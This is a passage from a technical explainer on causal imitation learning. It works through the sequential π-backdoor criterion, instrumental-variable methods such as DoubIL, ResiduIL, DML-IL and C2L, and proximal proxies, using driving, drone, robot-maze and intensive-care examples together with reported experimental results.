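Suppose the light is on half the time and the drone reads it correctly in 80% of cases. Among frames where the reading is "on", 80% of drivers brake, and among frames where it is "off", 20% do. Let p be the driver's true probability of braking when the light is on, and q the probability when it is off. Then

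0.8p + 0.2q = 0.8 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2

The only solution is p = 1 and q = 0, so drivers always brake for the light and never brake without it. A policy cloned from the raw readings would have failed to brake for the light one time in five.

If the drone doesn't register the light at all, the engineer knows only that half the drivers brake, so p + q = 1. This is consistent with drivers who always brake for the light, drivers who never do, and everything in between. In a simulation of this kind, Etesami and Geiger needed an added assumption about how drivers respond to the light to choose a policy. Random disturbances that neither the person nor the imitator sees are a different problem. Shao and colleagues address it by using the recorded history as an instrumental variable.

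### Can anyone draw the diagram?

All of these theorems assume a correct causal diagram, which can't be derived from the recorded data alone. In the tail-light example, the footage would look the same if the driver ignored the light and tossed a coin. Whoever draws the diagram has to know that drivers look at tail lights, and has to judge whether anything else drivers notice affects the outcome.

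Medical researchers regularly draw such diagrams, which they call directed acyclic graphs, but they often don't justify them or follow them. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 of them. The researchers gave no justification for the arrows in 50, and they reported consulting experts for only 11. In 39 cases, they adjusted for different variables from those their diagram required. Some left out confounders they had drawn, mostly because they had no data on them.

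Hidden variables matter most for imitation, but researchers often omit them from causal diagrams. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* found 144 health studies that made their diagrams available, and only 37% of the diagrams included an unobserved variable. The diagrams had 12 variables and 29 arrows on average. Twelve variables allow up to 66 arrows, so a diagram of this size leaves out 37, and each missing arrow is a claim that one variable does not directly influence another.

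Asking experts may help, but *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* notes that little is known about how to ask them, and that there is no clear rule for how many common causes to include. Demonstrators are the obvious experts on their own decisions, but a driver who brakes in half a second may not be able to list everything that contributed to the decision.

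Defenders of the method reply that working without a diagram doesn't avoid the assumptions. *Lost without a cause* concedes that nobody can draw a perfect diagram, but argues that a careful one makes the assumptions visible to critics. *Let's DAG in* describes what can go wrong without one. In one project, 174 research teams analyzed the same two datasets and some reached opposite conclusions, largely because they had included different variables. An engineer who feeds a clone every recorded input has also chosen variables, and the left car example shows that this choice can be bad.

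*Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* recommends drawing every plausible diagram and checking whether the same variables work in all of them. This suits imitation well, because a set of inputs that passes the π-backdoor test in a diagram with all the doubtful arrows also passes when any of them are removed. But a cautious engineer who isn't sure what the driver noticed has to draw a hidden variable that influences both the action and the outcome, and then no set of inputs passes. Cloning can therefore pass the test only if someone is willing to rule out such a variable.

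These diagrams also can't contain loops, so a diagram of two drivers who keep reacting to each other needs separate variables for each moment. The single decision then becomes a sequence of decisions.

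## What changes when there are many decisions in a row?

An imitator making a single decision can sometimes use other inputs in place of one it lacks. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, a driver reacts to car horns that the imitator can't hear. The horns depend only on the cars ahead, behind and to the side. An imitator with cameras facing all of them can infer when the driver would have heard a horn, so it matches the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side camera, no policy scores more than 0.5.

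With two decisions, an imitator can fail even though the inputs for each action pass a check that looks reasonable.

### Two actions and two coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, U₁ and U₂, out of the camera's view. The person sees U₁ and takes a first action, X₁. A recorded signal Z then shows whether the two coins differ, and the person takes a second action, X₂. Kumor and colleagues use these equations, where ⊕ again means "exclusive or" and ¬ swaps 0 and 1:

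X₁ = U₁

Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂

X₂ = Z

Y = ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

The outcome Y is good if the two actions differ when U₂ is 1 and agree when U₂ is 0. The person's actions always meet this condition, because X₁ ⊕ X₂ = U₁ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂ = U₂, so the person scores 1.

The imitator never sees U₁. If Z = 0, the coins are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, and any pair of actions is good in one case and bad in the other. The same is true when Z = 1, so every policy scores 0.5. A clone copies Z in its second action, as the person did, but its first action is a coin toss independent of U₁.

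This example satisfies the sequential backdoor, a rule for sequences of actions that Pearl and Robins published in 1995. For each action, the engineer erases the arrows that leave it and the arrows that enter later actions. The inputs chosen so far and the earlier actions must then block every path from the action to the outcome. X₂ satisfies the rule because Z is its only cause and the imitator can see Z. X₁ satisfies it because the collider Z blocks the only remaining path, X₁ ← U₁ → Z ← U₂ → Y.

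The rule of Pearl and Robins fails here because it erases the arrow from Z to X₂. The imitator's second action depends on Z, so the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y exists when the imitator acts. Pearl and Robins designed the rule for evaluating plans. If the outcome were recorded, an engineer could use the rule to calculate how well any fixed pair of actions would do, and the answer would be 0.5 for each pair. This is another case where the outcome of a policy is identifiable but the person's success isn't imitable.

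### The sequential π-backdoor

Kumor and colleagues correct the rule by checking each action in a diagram where the later actions already follow the imitator's policy. The engineer chooses a set of inputs Zᵢ for each action Xᵢ, using only variables recorded before that action. To check Xᵢ, the engineer replaces all the arrows into each later action with arrows from the inputs the imitator will use for it. Earlier actions keep the arrows that show how the person chose them.

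In this altered diagram, Xᵢ passes if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- **Blocking:** once the arrows that leave Xᵢ are gone, Zᵢ blocks every path between Xᵢ and the outcome.
- **No influence:** no chain of arrows leads from Xᵢ to the outcome.

The inputs satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion if every action passes. The imitator then takes each action with the same probability as the person did given those inputs, P(xᵢ | zᵢ).

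The blocking condition is the single-decision test applied to the altered diagram. The no-influence condition allows for cases where the imitator can't get an action right but its later actions remove that action's effects.

In the coin example, the imitator must use Z for its second action, because otherwise the path X₂ ← Z ← U₂ → Y stays open. The altered diagram for X₁ therefore contains the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y. Only Z could block this path, but Z appears after the first action. Even if Z appeared earlier, using it would open the path through U₂. X₁ also affects the outcome directly, so X₁ fails both conditions.

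The person and the imitator could still share this task. Kumor and colleagues note in a longer version of their paper that the person has to keep control of X₁, but the imitator can take over X₂. The imitator then only has to copy Z for the outcome to always be good.

The criterion is sufficient because the imitator can take over passing actions one at a time, starting with the last. If the last action passes, the imitator can take it over without changing the distribution of outcomes. This gives a new model in which the person takes every action but the last, and its diagram is the altered diagram for the second-to-last action. If that action also passes, the imitator can take it over in the same way, and so on back to the first.

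### Making up for an early mistake

This example fits another of Kumor and colleagues' diagrams. An accident on one of two roads causes a queue there. A driver hears about it on the radio and moves into the lane for the other road. At the fork, the driver follows the lane the car is in. On one trip in ten, traffic forces the driver back into the wrong lane before the fork, and the driver ends up in the queue. The log contains the lane change, the car's lane and, just before the fork, a view of the queue, but not the radio report.

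The imitator has to choose a lane before the queue comes into view, so it can only guess. What happens at the fork depends on its inputs there:

| Input at the fork | What the imitator learns | Trips that avoid the queue |
|---|---|---|
| The lane | Follow the lane | 50% |
| The lane and the queue | Follow the lane | 50% |
| The queue | Turn away from the queue nine times in ten | 90% |

The driver also avoids the queue on 90% of trips. Giving the imitator both inputs doesn't help, because the lane alone fully predicts the driver's turn. The imitator matches the driver only if it ignores the driver's reason for turning.

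In the altered diagram, an arrow from the queue to the turn replaces the arrow from the lane to the turn. The lane change no longer influences the outcome, so it meets the no-influence condition. An engineer applying the single-decision test to the lane change would have rejected it, because the accident links it to the queue, which isn't visible yet.

This repair works only if being in the wrong lane does no other harm. If swerving across at the last moment could cause a crash, the diagram would need an arrow from the lane to the outcome, and the task would fail the test. The task would also fail if the queue came into view only after the fork.

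A later action may also repair an earlier mistake only some of the time. One of Kumor and colleagues' proofs uses a model that amounts to a game with two envelopes. Each holds a 0 or a 1, chosen by a coin toss. A player picks an envelope, someone else opens one of the two, and the player then names a number, winning if it matches the one in the envelope they picked. The demonstrator knows in advance which envelope will be opened, so it picks that one and reads out the number. The imitator picks the envelope that will be opened only half the time and otherwise has to guess the number, so it wins 75% of games at best. If it knew the other person's choice before picking, it could always win.

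### Finding the inputs

The inputs for a later action determine which inputs will work for an earlier one, so an engineer can't choose the inputs for each action separately. Trying every combination quickly becomes impossible. If each of five actions has ten possible inputs, and each input can be used or left out, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion.

Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram. It works backward from the outcome and builds a list of actions the imitator can take over, along with other variables that will stop mattering once it does. On the diagram of the accident, it goes through these steps:

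1. The turn is an action, and using the lane as its input would block every path to the outcome. The turn goes on the list.
2. The lane influences only the turn, which is already on the list. The imitator could base its turn on the earlier lane change instead, and the lane would then stop mattering. The lane goes on the list.
3. The queue directly influences the outcome, so it stays off the list.
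4. The lane change influences only the lane, which is on the list. It shares a hidden cause with the queue, but the queue is visible before the turn, so the imitator can base its turn on that. The lane change goes on the list.

The algorithm repeats these passes until the list stops growing. Both actions are now on the list, so the task is imitable. The imitator's inputs come from the smallest set of recorded variables that separates the list from everything else, which here is just the queue. The imitator chooses its lane without any input, matching how often drivers chose each lane, and bases its turn on the queue.

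Kumor and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds suitable inputs whenever they exist. They also prove that if any action is missing from the final list, the diagram fits some model in which no imitator can succeed. The sequential π-backdoor is therefore sufficient and necessary. As with a single decision, a failed test means only that the diagram can't guarantee success.

### How much do the wrong inputs cost?

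Kumor and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a clone's inputs. They drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and measured the average difference between the demonstrator's expected outcome and the clone's:

| What the diagram contains | Sequential π-backdoor | Single-decision test for each action | Recorded inputs the demonstrator used | All recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
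| A misleading input | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| A necessary input that the demonstrator didn't use | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| An early mistake that a later action can repair | 0.04% | Rejects the task | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| No way to imitate | Rejects the task | Rejects the task | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Differences of about 0.05% come from the limited number of samples. Of the two simpler habits, using every recorded input fails on the first diagram, and using only what the demonstrator used fails on the second.

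But even the worst average error is about a quarter of one percent. As with a single decision, hidden state seems to cause much smaller errors in a typical random model than in one designed to cause large ones. The errors also varied a lot. For the third diagram, their standard deviation was larger than their average, so some models must have had errors well above the average.

In a second test, Kumor and colleagues designed a causal model in which the choice of inputs would matter, then altered drone recordings of highway traffic to fit it. Neural networks given the inputs chosen by the sequential criterion came close to the demonstrator's performance, while networks given either of the simpler choices didn't match it. This shows that ordinary supervised learning can carry out the method on continuous data. It isn't evidence that real drivers' decisions have this structure, because the researchers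 built it into the data.

*Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (2022) also blocks these paths at each time step, but trains the imitator adversarially instead of by cloning. It reports significantly better results than methods that ignore causality, on synthetic data and on a dataset of real highway driving.

### Inferring the demonstrator's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning, the main alternative to cloning, infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behavior and then looks for a policy that maximizes that reward. This way, an imitator can do better than a poor demonstrator. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver whose action X is good if it differs from a recorded variable Z. The driver acts at random and scores 0.5. Suppose the engineer knows that the expected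 reward has the form αX + βZ − γXZ, with 0 < α < γ. Choosing X = 1 instead of X = 0 then adds α when Z = 0 and loses γ − α when Z = 1, so the imitator learns to always choose the opposite of Z and scores 1.

An imitator that tries to infer the demonstrator's goal can still need the demonstrator's information, as Ruan and colleagues show by changing the example. The driver now hears a horn, U₁, and succeeds by copying it. The recorded variable is Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂, where U₂ is hidden wind, so Z alone reveals nothing about the horn. The driver succeeds every time, whatever the values of Z and X. The record therefore fits a reward that is the same for every action, and an imitator that maximizes this reward has no reason to prefer any action and scores 0.5.

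Ruan and colleagues first use the sequential π-backdoor to choose the inputs, dropping any that it doesn't need. The record then determines how much any policy would earn under each reward the engineer considers possible. The imitator picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall against the demonstrator across these rewards. This policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and it can do better if the engineer knows enough about the reward.

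### A compass in the wind

An input can seem harmless in every trial run and still make an imitator fail later. The wind-disturbed compass in Tagor and colleagues' mazes is one example. They also analyze a single-decision version, where the exact success rates are easy to calculate.

A robot reaches a junction with two routes to its goal. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, while the sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. Wind blows on a quarter of the trips, so the two routes have the same overall success rate. The expert can't detect the wind, so it has no reason to prefer either route and takes the one it is facing. It faces the sheltered route on two trips out of three. The compass gives the robot's direction correctly in calm weather and gives the opposite direction in wind.

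Tagor and colleagues compare five policies under the original wind and under stronger wind:

| Policy | Success with wind on 1/4 of trips | Success with wind on 3/4 of trips |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Clone without the compass | 75% | 58% |
| The same clone, always taking the likelier action | 75% | 75% |
| Clone with the compass | 72% | 52% |
| The same clone, always taking the likelier action | 69% | 40% |

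The compass helps predict what the expert will do. When it points to the sheltered route, the expert takes that route six times out of seven. But in wind, when the exposed route fails, the compass points to the exposed route on two trips out of three. A clone that follows the compass therefore makes choices that depend on the wind, although the expert's choices do not.

Under the original wind, the compass lowers performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise. The drop is much larger when the wind changes.

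Reweighting the demonstrations can't fix this. Spencer and colleagues proposed reweighting for clones that drift into unfamiliar situations, but here the clone stays in familiar ones. For every compass reading, the best prediction is that the expert follows the compass, and changing how much weight each reading gets doesn't alter that. Tagor and colleagues prove this for a class of methods that reweight situations or guard against the worst-case weighting.

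A network with memory has the same problem if it receives the compass readings, because its training does not penalize it for using an input that improves its predictions.

### From two actions to two thousand

The exact algorithm becomes slow in long tasks. Tagor and colleagues found that it took about seven seconds for a one-step task and 4.1 hours for a 2,000-step task. The set of inputs it selects can also grow with every step, since the whole history may influence the current action.

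Tagor and colleagues therefore run the algorithm on a short version of the task with k + 1 steps and apply the resulting pattern at every step of the full task, so the imitator uses selected variables from the last k steps only. They prove that this sliding window gives valid inputs if the causal structure is the same at every step and no variable depends on anything more than k steps back, even through hidden causes. In the mazes, k was 10 for a four-legged robot and 2 for a humanoid.

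Hidden causes can affect how long a window the imitator needs. In one of their examples, a one-step window leaves a path open through the action two steps back, even though every arrow and hidden cause spans only one step. The path runs through several colliders inside the window, and the imitator opens it by using them as inputs.

Tagor and colleagues deal with compounding error by combining the selected inputs with two existing forms of inverse reinforcement learning. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded steps and 0 for each of the imitator's own, and trains the imitator to maximize its future reward. An action that leads back toward the expert's path is worth more than one that leads away, so the imitator can learn to correct its drift. Causal IQ-Learn estimates each action's value and adjusts these values until the rewards they imply fit the expert's behavior.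 Neither method needs the true reward or new answers from the expert, but unlike cloning, both have the imitator practice in the maze.

Tagor and colleagues tested these two methods against cloning and adversarial imitation, each with and without the causal selection of inputs. The success rates were:

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal adversarial | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using all inputs |
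|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The humanoid faced hidden ground tremors instead of wind, and a vibration sensor replaced the compass. Its results in the large maze are weak evidence about the methods, because even the expert rarely succeeded there and each imitator had only 100 attempts, compared with 1,000 in the other mazes.

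Using the correct inputs didn't prevent compounding error. In the large maze, the causal clone of the four-legged robot followed the expert's path at first, then gradually drifted away and couldn't get back to it. Adversarial training failed because the second network can't give useful feedback about the later part of a maze until the imitator has reached it. In the large maze, the robot learned to move sensibly through only about the first two-thirds.

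The zeros in the last column reflect a change in the wind as well as confounding. During training, when the wind was like the wind in the demonstrations, the robots with a compass did about as well as those without one, and sometimes better. The robots with a compass failed after Tagor and colleagues changed the wind. Trial runs in familiar conditions would therefore not have revealed the problem, but if conditions stay the same, the compass is also less of a risk than the zeros suggest.

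Further tests with a weaker disturbance support this reading. When the compass was disturbed at 15% of the usual strength, adversarial imitation solved the medium maze in 80.5% of attempts with the compass and 76.6% without it. At half strength, SQIL and IQ-Learn with the compass failed every time. Even a slight disturbance was harmful in the large maze, where Causal SQIL succeeded in 51.8% of attempts and the best method that used the compass in only 21.2%.

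All the demonstrators in these tests were programs. Tagor and colleagues made them by cloning existing demonstrations and then improving the clones by trial and error in the windy or shaking mazes. The programs couldn't detect the wind or the tremors either, which is partly why they failed so often and why an imitator could sometimes beat them. The mazes don't fully satisfy the sequential π-backdoor, because the expert knows the robot's orientation or speed and the imitator doesn't. Leaving out the compass removes one source of error, but the high success rates are an experimental result, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the imitator will match the expert.

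Human demonstrators are also likely to violate the sliding window's assumption that hidden influences are short-lived. The assumption suits simulated robots, where a gust of wind affects the motion only briefly. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that lasting hidden goals, slowly changing conditions and the intentions of other agents would violate it. A driver's destination or an icy road can matter for a whole trip, which is far longer than a window of ten steps.

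## Can the person's policy be recovered when unseen disturbances affect both states and actions?

Choosing the right inputs can't remove the wind's effect from the recordings of the drone pilot who flies in persistent wind, because the wind affects both the drone's position and its recorded heading. Swamy and colleagues call a disturbance that affects more than one step temporally correlated noise. Unlike noise that is independent for each action, it doesn't average out with enough data.

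### A correction of half strength

Suppose the log gives the drone's position z, in meters to the right of the line, and its position s one step later. In between, a gust moves the drone by u meters, so s = z + u. The pilot now tries to return to the line, which takes a movement of −s, but the gust is still blowing. The recorded movement is therefore a = −s + u. Let z and u be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, which gives each a variance of 1:

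| Earlier position z | Gust u (hidden) | Position s | Intended movement | Recorded movement a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

For a clone whose only input is s, the average movement is −1 at s = 2, 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = −2. The clone therefore learns a = −0.5s, which is half the pilot's correction. Ordinary regression gives the same slope, Cov(s, a)/Var(s) = −1/2, however long the log is.

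If we group the rows by z instead, the average position is 1 and the average movement is −1 when z = 1. When z = −1, the averages are −1 and 1. The gusts average to zero in both groups, so the difference between the groups reflects only how the pilot responds to position. Position differs by 2 meters and movement by −2, which gives the pilot's true slope of −1. The equivalent formula is Cov(z, a)/Cov(z, s) = −1/1.

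The clone flies less accurately than the pilot because it corrects only half its distance from the line at each step. In still air, a pilot who starts 2 meters off the line returns to it in one step, while the clone is still 0.25 meters away after three. If the wind pushes the drone 1 meter to the right at every step, the pilot stays 1 meter off the line. The clone settles at 2 meters, where its 1-meter correction cancels the push.

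The clone fits the log perfectly when it gets z as an extra input, since a = −z in every row. But that rule includes the effect of the logged gusts, and when the clone flies in wind, new gusts add to that effect.

### What makes a variable an instrument

The drone's earlier position z is an instrument because it meets three requirements. It shifts the state, the drone's present position. It is independent of the confounder, the gust, because the gust hadn't started yet. It affects the action, the pilot's movement, only through the present position, provided the pilot looks only at where the drone is now.

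Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a program trained on sales records may infer that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs can serve as an instrument because they change the price but not people's wish to travel. For an imitator learning how the airline's experts set profit margins, however, unrecorded costs like these are a confounder rather than an instrument.

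Instruments can succeed where the tests on causal diagrams fail, because they use an assumption that a diagram doesn't contain. Swamy and colleagues assume that the noise is added to the intended action, and they note that without this assumption an engineer can only put upper and lower limits on the pilot's response.

### Two ways to use earlier states

In Swamy and colleagues' model, each push enters the recorded action at its own step and at the next one:

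aₜ = π(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The state sₜ depends on the previous recorded action, so it also contains uₜ₋₁, which makes uₜ₋₁ the confounder. The state sₜ₋₁ came before uₜ₋₁ and can serve as the instrument. If gusts lasted longer, the engineer would have to use an earlier state.

A person's response needn't be a straight line, so a ratio of covariances isn't enough in general. The engineer looks instead for a policy whose errors average to zero for every value of the instrument:

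E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0

This is a moment condition. In the drone example, the policy −s satisfies it because its error, u, averages to zero for both values of z. The clone's policy, −0.5s, fails it because its error averages −0.5 when z = 1 and 0.5 when z = −1.

DoubIL, the first of two methods in the paper, needs a simulator:

1. Clone the recorded actions, noise included.
2. Start the simulator from each recorded state sₜ₋₁ and let the clone act, to produce possible versions of sₜ.
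3. Train a second policy so that its average action over these versions matches the recorded action aₜ.

The simulated states contain gusts of the usual strength, but not the particular gust that is in the recorded action. The averaging in step 3 is essential. From z = 1, the simulated positions are 2 and 0, which average to 1, and the recorded movement is −1, so the slope is −1. If the engineer instead regressed the recorded movements on single simulated positions, the slope would be −0.5 again. The paper's general formula includes the average, but its short algorithm listing leaves it out.

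ResiduIL needs only the recordings. It trains the policy π against an adversary f, which tries to predict the policy's error from the earlier state. The adversary maximizes, and the policy minimizes, the quantity

E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) · f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

Training ends when the adversary has nothing left to predict. In the drone example, the amount it can still predict is 0.25 with the clone's policy and 0 with the pilot's. Ordinary squared error ranks the policies in the opposite order, at 0.5 for the clone's and 1 for the pilot's, so an engineer who judged them by how well they predict recorded movements would wrongly choose the clone's.

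Swamy and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots. They used trained programs as demonstrators and added some of the previous step's noise to each action. Both methods came closer than cloning did to what the demonstrators would have done without the noise. On the two robots, both methods nearly matched the demonstrators' performance when given enough recordings.

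Comparing the clone with the corrected policy also tests for hidden noise. If the instrument is valid, the clone's action minus the corrected policy's action equals the average noise in that state. At s = 2, the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1, which matches the gust in that row of the table.

### Separating what the expert knew from what nobody knew

Shao and colleagues treat both kinds of hidden influence from their ticket-price example together. The variable vₜ represents what only the expert sees, such as seasonal demand, and uₜ represents the noise that nobody sees, such as operating costs.

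The derivation relies on two assumptions about the noise uₜ. First, the noise is additive with mean zero, so that aₜ = π_E(sₜ, vₜ) + uₜ, where π_E is the expert's policy. Second, its effect is gone after a horizon of k steps. As written, the second assumption makes uₜ independent of the noise exactly k steps earlier, but the derivation needs the slightly stronger condition that uₜ is independent of everything up to that step.

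The imitator doesn't see vₜ, so the best it can do is choose the average of the expert's intended actions given the history:

π(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, vₜ) | hₜ]

A clone with the full history learns something different:

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π(hₜ) + E[uₜ | hₜ]

The last term isn't zero, because the most recent states and actions carry traces of the noise. Now suppose we know only the history up to k steps ago, and average over everything that could have happened since:

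E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] + E[uₜ | hₜ₋ₖ]

This time the last term is zero, because a history that old contains no information about the present noise. What remains is the moment condition

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The old history is the instrument. The policy π satisfies the moment condition, but so do other policies. The full-history clone always satisfies it, because averaging the clone's predictions over the last k steps gives the average recorded action. In the drone example, the rule a = −z satisfies it, as does the pilot's own rule, a = −s. An engineer can therefore recover π only by also limiting how the learned policy may use the last k steps. Swamy and colleagues' policies use only the current state, which excludes a = −z. Without such a limit, the moment condition doesn't identify the history-based policy, although Shao and colleagues state that their assumptions do.

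Their algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a generator that takes the history up to step t − k and produces possible continuations up to step t. It then trains the policy on the generated histories to match the actions that follow. The condition concerns averages, so training has to average the policy's output over many continuations of the same early history, as in DoubIL. A more careful version splits the recordings into parts and never trains the policy on the part used to train the generator, which keeps the generator's errors from biasing the policy.

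### What the guarantee contains

Shao and colleagues prove that the imitation gap, summed over a run, is at most

T² (c · ε · ν + 2δ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- T is the number of steps, squared as in the worst case for ordinary cloning.
- ε is the remaining error in the moment condition after training.
- ν measures the weakness of the instrument. It is the largest ratio, over all the policies the engineer allows, of a policy's true distance from the expert to its error in the moment condition.
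- c measures how visible a small difference between two actions is once the noise is added. It is 1/2 for normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and smaller for wider noise.
- δ measures how much of what the expert saw can't be inferred from the history.

For policies of the form βs in the drone example, ν is 1 divided by the correlation between z and s, or about 1.4. If an old state had a correlation of 0.1 with the present one, ν would be 10. Shao and colleagues prove that ν never falls as the horizon k grows.

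With T = 100, c = 0.5, ε = 0.001, ν = 2 and δ = 0, the bound is 10, out of a possible total reward of about 100. If δ is 0.01, the bound rises to 210, which is more than the possible total reward, so it no longer rules anything out. More recordings can reduce ε but not δ.

The bound is finite only if the engineer excludes the full-history clone from the set of allowed policies. That clone has no error in the moment condition but differs from the expert, which makes ν infinite. For the same reason, the set must also exclude the target policy π itself whenever the history doesn't fully reveal what the expert saw. The bound also assumes that the expert never acts at random and that the imitator will face the same kind of noise.

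### Longer and longer noise

Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulation of the ticket prices and on three simulated robots that had to follow a changing target speed. The recordings left out the target speed, but the robots' recorded positions were scaled by it, so the history contained clues to it. Every imitator learned from 40 runs of 500 steps, with noise horizons from 1 to 20 steps.

Cloning failed in all four tasks, with or without history. An adapted version of ResiduIL removed much of the noise but couldn't respond to the hidden demand or target speed, because its policy took only the current state as input. DML-IL did best in every task, though its results got worse as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps in the pricing task, DML-IL was hardly better than ResiduIL. The hidden demand in that task changed about every 30 steps, so a history that ended 20 steps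 earlier contained little information about it.

The result also depends on how the engineer solves the moment condition. Shao and colleagues tried two other published solvers in place of their own. Only one worked well on the ticket-price task, and neither worked well on the four-legged robot task.

DML-IL has to be told the horizon. In another test the noise lasted 10 steps, but the researchers gave the algorithm smaller numbers. A reward of 1 is the performance of the expert without noise, and 0 is that of random actions:

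| Horizon given to DML-IL | Running robot | Ticket prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The robot tolerated an error of four steps but performed much worse at five, while the pricing imitator's performance declined steadily. Choosing too long a horizon keeps the instrument valid but weakens it. Shao and colleagues say that engineers generally can't confirm the true value of k from data, so they have to rely on knowledge of the task.

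### Can the recordings show which states are valid instruments?

In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) try to find the horizon from the recordings. Their example is a distracted driver whose phone use affects both speed and steering through several traffic situations. DoubIL and ResiduIL use the state one step back, and both performed clearly worse when the noise affected three actions in a row instead of two.

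Their method, C2L, tests earlier states one at a time, beginning with the most recent. For each candidate, it finds the policy that satisfies the moment condition and subtracts the policy's action from the recorded action to get the leftover error. It then checks whether this error is independent of the candidate. Independence is a stronger requirement than the moment condition, which only ensures that the error averages to zero for every value of the candidate. Under independence, the spread of the errors must not depend on the candidate either.

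In the drone table, using z as the candidate gives the policy −s and a leftover error u, which is independent of z. The present position s is an invalid candidate because it contains the gust. Using s gives the policy −0.5s, with an error of 0 when the drone is 2 meters off the line and 1 or −1 when it is on the line. The error averages zero at every position, but its spread depends on s, so the test rejects s as a candidate.

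If z and u were normally distributed, the same test would fail, because the leftover error would still be uncorrelated with s, and jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent. Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate, valid or not, passes when everything is linear and normally distributed. They also prove that only valid candidates pass in linear models with some non-normal noise, given unlimited data. For nonlinear models, they prove the same under a technical condition on how the leftover error and the candidate vary together.

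In three simulated tasks with noise that lasted three to seven steps, C2L eventually identified the right state more than 80% of the time, and about 90% of the time for the two robots. But it accepts the first candidate for which the test finds no dependence, and with little data the test often misses a dependence that exists. With a small dataset, C2L is therefore likely to choose a state that is too recent, which is the harmful kind of mistake in Shao and colleagues' table. Zeng and colleagues also warn that the method may do worse if the noise acts differently at different times.

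### Noisy measurements as proxies

An engineer may have no valid instrument but several imperfect measurements, or proxies, of the hidden state. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui (2020) treat recorded variables as at best proxies for the true confounders and show that the right combination of proxies can still reveal a causal effect. Bo and Ghassami apply this idea to imitation in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, with a method called CausIL.

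Consider an invented example from intensive care. A patient's severity is hidden, and 30% of all patients are severely ill. When blood pressure is low, clinicians step up treatment for the severely ill and not for the others. A lab reading is high for 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the rest. The log contains the readings, the pressures and the treatments. Among patients whose pressure is low now, it shows:

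| Pressure one hour earlier | Lab reading is high | Clinician steps up treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 90% |
| Normal | 50% | 50% |

The engineer looks for two weights, h₁ for a high reading and h₀ for a low one, that reproduce the treatment rates:

0.74h₁ + 0.26h₀ = 0.90 and 0.50h₁ + 0.50h₀ = 0.50

The solution is h₁ = 4/3 and h₀ = −1/3. Of all patients, 38% have a high reading, so applying the weights to everyone gives 0.38 × 4/3 − 0.62 × 1/3 = 0.30. This is how often clinicians would step up treatment if someone could set a randomly chosen patient's pressure to low. The engineer found this rate without seeing anyone's severity and, unlike in Etesami and Geiger's drone camera calculation, without knowing the reading's error rates.

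The calculation requires that the earlier pressure not influence the treatment directly and that the reading depend only on severity. Severity must also be the only confounder, and each pressure must be possible at each level of severity. Both proxies must be informative enough. If the two rows of the table had the same share of high readings, the equations would have no unique solution. With more levels of severity, each proxy needs at least as many values as there are levels. For continuous measurements, a function replaces the weights, and Bo and Ghassami have to assume that this function exists.

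CausIL then always takes the action that the clinicians would choose most often, which here is not to step up treatment. A clone that is given only the low blood pressure might step it up. In this example, between 50% and 90% of the patients who actually have low pressure are severely ill, depending on their earlier pressure, so clinicians treat at least half of them more intensively. CausIL's target does not account for the fact that low pressure in a real patient is evidence of severe illness.

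The clone would therefore agree with the clinicians more often in an unchanged hospital. Bo and Ghassami accept that cloning from the measurements is often sensible when conditions stay the same, but their target has an advantage when the measuring equipment changes, because it depends on how common severe illness is and not on how the device reports it.

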